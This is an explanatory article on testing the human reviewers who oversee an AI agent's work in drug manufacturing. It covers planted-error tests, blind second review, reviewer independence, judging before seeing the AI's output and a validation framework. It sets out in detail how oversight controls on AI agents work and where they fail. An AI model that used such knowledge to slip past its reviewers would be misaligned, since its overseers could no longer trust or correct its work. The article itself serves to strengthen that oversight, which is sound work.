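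### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. Screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of the added images.

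In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at one European airport. The airport had also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of nearly 1,200 such attempts. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

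The false threats were easier to find, however, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of such images. According to Buser and colleagues, the screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic.

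The average score rose above 90% over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Once most screeners scored near the maximum, it took more tests to tell them apart. Reliability here means the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average.

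*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) proposes planting errors for people who oversee AI agents to find. Missing one could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. The paper also suggests rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task to prevent fatigue and too much deference to the agent. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and does not test either idea on people who oversee agents.

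### What 18 out of 20 shows

Suppose a firm plants 20 errors among an AI agent's investigation reports, and a reviewer finds 18. The best estimate of the catch rate is 90%, but luck plays a large part in a test this small. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

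With *p* at 0.9 and *n* at 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. If the reviewer also found 36 real errors, a catch rate of 90% would mean that about 4 others got through, compared with about 15 at 70% and about 1 at 97%.

To decide whether a reviewer is closer to 90% or 70%, the firm can set a pass mark. These are the chances that each kind of reviewer would pass:

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 70% |
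|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 95% | 5% |

The firm therefore needs about 40 planted errors to keep both kinds of mistake down to 5%. Comparing two reviewers directly takes more, because luck affects both scores. If one catches 90% and the other 70%, the firm must give each reviewer about 62 planted errors to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The airport needed even more tests per person, probably because most of its screeners differed by much less than 20 percentage points.

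Reviewing 41 planted errors takes about 10 hours at 15 minutes each, and someone also has to write convincing ones. Collecting the results may take much longer. If the firm plants errors in 2% of reports and a reviewer handles ten reports a day, the reviewer will need 205 working days to reach 41. Pooling results across reviewers is faster. If ten reviewers get ten planted errors each and find 90 of the 100, the interval for the group is 83% to 94%. The firm would then know whether review works in general, but not which reviewers are weak.

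### Keeping planted errors out of real records

An error planted in a real batch record could do damage, unlike the false bomb at an airport, which exists only on the screen. Suppose the firm changes the recorded weight of the painkiller's active ingredient from 50 kg to 55 kg. If the reviewer misses the change and nobody reverses it, the firm may release tablets under a false record. If the reviewer catches it, the firm may hold a good batch and investigate something that never happened. Even if staff correct everything, the audit trail will show that someone deliberately entered false data, and an inspector might treat that as falsification.

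A parallel test set avoids this. The firm copies old reports or writes fictional ones, gives them batch numbers that do not exist, and plants the errors in them. It keeps these reports in a separate system that cannot send anything to the official records, and records the reviewers' decisions as test results. The set should also include correct reports so that the firm can measure how often reviewers reject good work, which the airport's data could not show.

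A test of reviewers can mislead if they know they are taking it. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that the announced tests forensic laboratories use do not resemble routine casework and may overstate accuracy, partly because analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore runs blind tests as well. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center creates mock cases that mimic real ones and sends them through its normal workflow.

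A drug maker could combine the two approaches by showing real and test reports in one work list while storing them in separate systems. The software would reveal each test after the reviewer's decision but before asking for a binding signature. The firm would have to validate this software, and reviewers might soon learn to recognize the tests.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first decision

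Blind second review uses real errors, so the firm does not have to invent any. It takes a random sample of the reports someone has already reviewed and gives a second reviewer the originals, without the first reviewer's decision or comments. (CLIA's rescreening of some negative cervical slides is a related check.)

Suppose the first reviewer found 30 errors in the sample and the second found 24, including 18 that the first had also found. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If the two miss errors independently, the total number of errors is about:

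30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together, the two reviewers found 36 different errors, so both missed about four others. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher than estimated and both catch rates are lower. Someone also has to decide whether each disputed finding is an error.

The method takes much more time when errors are rare. If 1% of reports are wrong and the second reviewer catches 70% of the errors, the firm needs nearly 5,900 second reviews to collect 41 errors. At 15 minutes each, those reviews take almost 1,500 hours, compared with 10 hours to review 41 planted errors. But the second reviews also find real mistakes that the first reviewer missed.

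### Reviewers with nothing to gain from approval

A large trial of independent review in the Indian state of Gujarat also used random rechecks. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who reported on their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did, according to a research summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

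In the trial, researchers assigned auditors to some of the plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked a random selection of the auditors' reports. According to 3ie's *Strengthening environmental audits improves reporting and reduces pollution* (2019), the auditors also received a bonus for accuracy in the second year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants a false pass, and that the plants cut their pollution.

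This is strong evidence, because the researchers compared plants under the old and new systems and found that the reforms reduced actual pollution. But the trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the separation would have achieved without the rechecks. The auditors also seem to have been dishonest more than inattentive, and a quality reviewer who sincerely trusts an AI agent may not respond in the same way.

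A drug maker cannot copy the whole arrangement, since it employs its own quality unit. But it can keep production managers from setting reviewers' pay, and assign reports at random so that nobody can choose a lenient reviewer. It can also bar the manager who bought the agent from approving its work. Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. A small firm may not have enough qualified people to do this.

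### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Kunar tested the effect of judging a mammogram before seeing a computer's marks on it. The participants were 20 students who had not been trained to read mammograms, and one mammogram in ten contained a cancer. In one session, the marks appeared with the mammogram. In the other, the students answered first, then saw the marks and answered again. They missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they answered first. False alarms did not differ significantly.

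Judging first helped mostly when the computer's marks were in the wrong place. When the marks were correct, the students who had judged first missed more cancers (11% versus 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answers. The computer in this experiment failed to mark 40% of the cancers correctly. With a more reliable aid, the marks would be correct in nearly every case, and judging first might no longer reduce the total number of misses.

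Some researchers worry that people will search less carefully at first if they know the computer's answer is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study that supports this concern, but the students in her experiment still did better overall.

A quality reviewer can judge first without repeating the agent's whole investigation, by recording one important judgment, such as whether a deviation is high, medium or low risk, before seeing the AI's rating. This might take a minute or two. It would leave a record of how often the reviewer changed a rating to match the AI's, and the firm could check a sample of those changes to see which rating was right.

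### Daily limits and trends

A limit on items per reviewer is meant to leave enough time for each item, but it cannot ensure that reviewers use the time well. There is also little evidence on where to set the limit. CLIA limits how many cervical slides a person may read in a day, and the EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over those 20 minutes. A firm could set its own limit by comparing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch at different workloads.

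Trend review looks for patterns across many decisions, by reviewer, site and type of record. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for three warning signs: reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. This takes little extra work if the firm's systems already record the data. But fewer corrections may also mean that the AI has improved, as Dreamer acknowledged to O'Connell.

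When reviewers correct fewer errors, planted errors can help show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers are missing more. Suppose reviewers corrected 45 real errors last quarter and caught 90% of the planted ones, which suggests that the agent made about 50 errors. This quarter they correct only 18. If they still catch 90% of the planted errors, the agent probably made about 20 and has improved. If they now catch only 36%, the agent probably still made about 50, and about 32 got through.

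### Validating the reviewer along with the agent

Drug makers already validate their equipment and software. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, November 2026) presents a framework that extends validation to the people who review an AI agent's work. The group, mostly from AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, designed it for planning and running clinical trials, but they suggest it could also be useful in manufacturing.

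A firm first scores the agent's risk as if nobody were going to review its work:

risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Autonomy is scored from 1 to 10. The other three factors are multipliers that start at 1 and rise as errors become harder to undo, harder to trace or more dangerous to patients. An agent that plans and carries out an investigation into the tablet yield might score 8 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 12.5, which is high under the framework. Adding a human reviewer does not reduce that score. The review is a control, like a restriction on which files the agent can open, and the firm has to test it before relying on it to reduce the remaining risk.

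Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. In their example, an agent ranks possible sites for a drug trial but loses the data on which sites have capacity. A reviewer who sees only the final ranking may have no way to notice the loss. A firm could test for this problem by removing a weighing record from the material its investigation agent retrieves, then checking whether reviewers can tell from the screen that the record is missing. If none can, the firm needs to change what the screen shows.

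The framework is largely untested. Its risk multipliers are illustrative, and when Burugupalli and colleagues tried smaller ones, three of their four examples dropped to a lower risk category. They plan to evaluate the framework on three to five AI systems for 12 to 18 months, and have not yet reported how many errors any reviewer caught.

### Objections to planting errors

Planting errors makes errors more common, which could make reviewers more alert. If 1% of an agent's reports are wrong and the firm plants errors in another 2%, reviewers encounter about three times as many errors. Experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that this can improve detection. In one, students found 68% of rare targets in ordinary searches and 76% when the researchers added extra ones, with no significant increase in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets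 seem more common, rather than through the feedback that came with them.

The objection still holds for measurement. A catch rate measured with planted errors applies only while the planting continues, and only to similar errors. The students got no better at finding a kind of target that the researchers never added. A firm that plants only wrong numbers will therefore learn little about whether its reviewers notice a missing test. A yearly test with many errors in a single session will probably overstate how well people do in ordinary weeks.

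Monitoring may also make staff distrust the firm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data for other purposes, and that people may work toward the measure instead of the goal. The airport study shows that such a program can run for years with the staff's knowledge, but the study did not measure their trust. A firm has good reason not to punish people for poor scores on small tests, since a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would fail the 20-error test 13% of the time. The firm could publish only group results and use individual results for training once it had enough of them.

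A third criticism is that the effort would be better spent on testing the AI model. If an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers miss 30% of them, halving either the agent's errors or the reviewers' miss rate would cut the number that get through from 30 to 15. The firm should choose whichever is cheaper, but it can't compare them until it measures how many errors its reviewers miss. If they catch almost nothing, the money is probably better spent on testing the model, and the firm should stop relying on review to make up for a weak model, even though clause 3.3 of the draft Annex 22 would allow this. Testing the model also supplies realistic errors to plant, because the agent's past mistakes are the best guide to what reviewers will need to catch.
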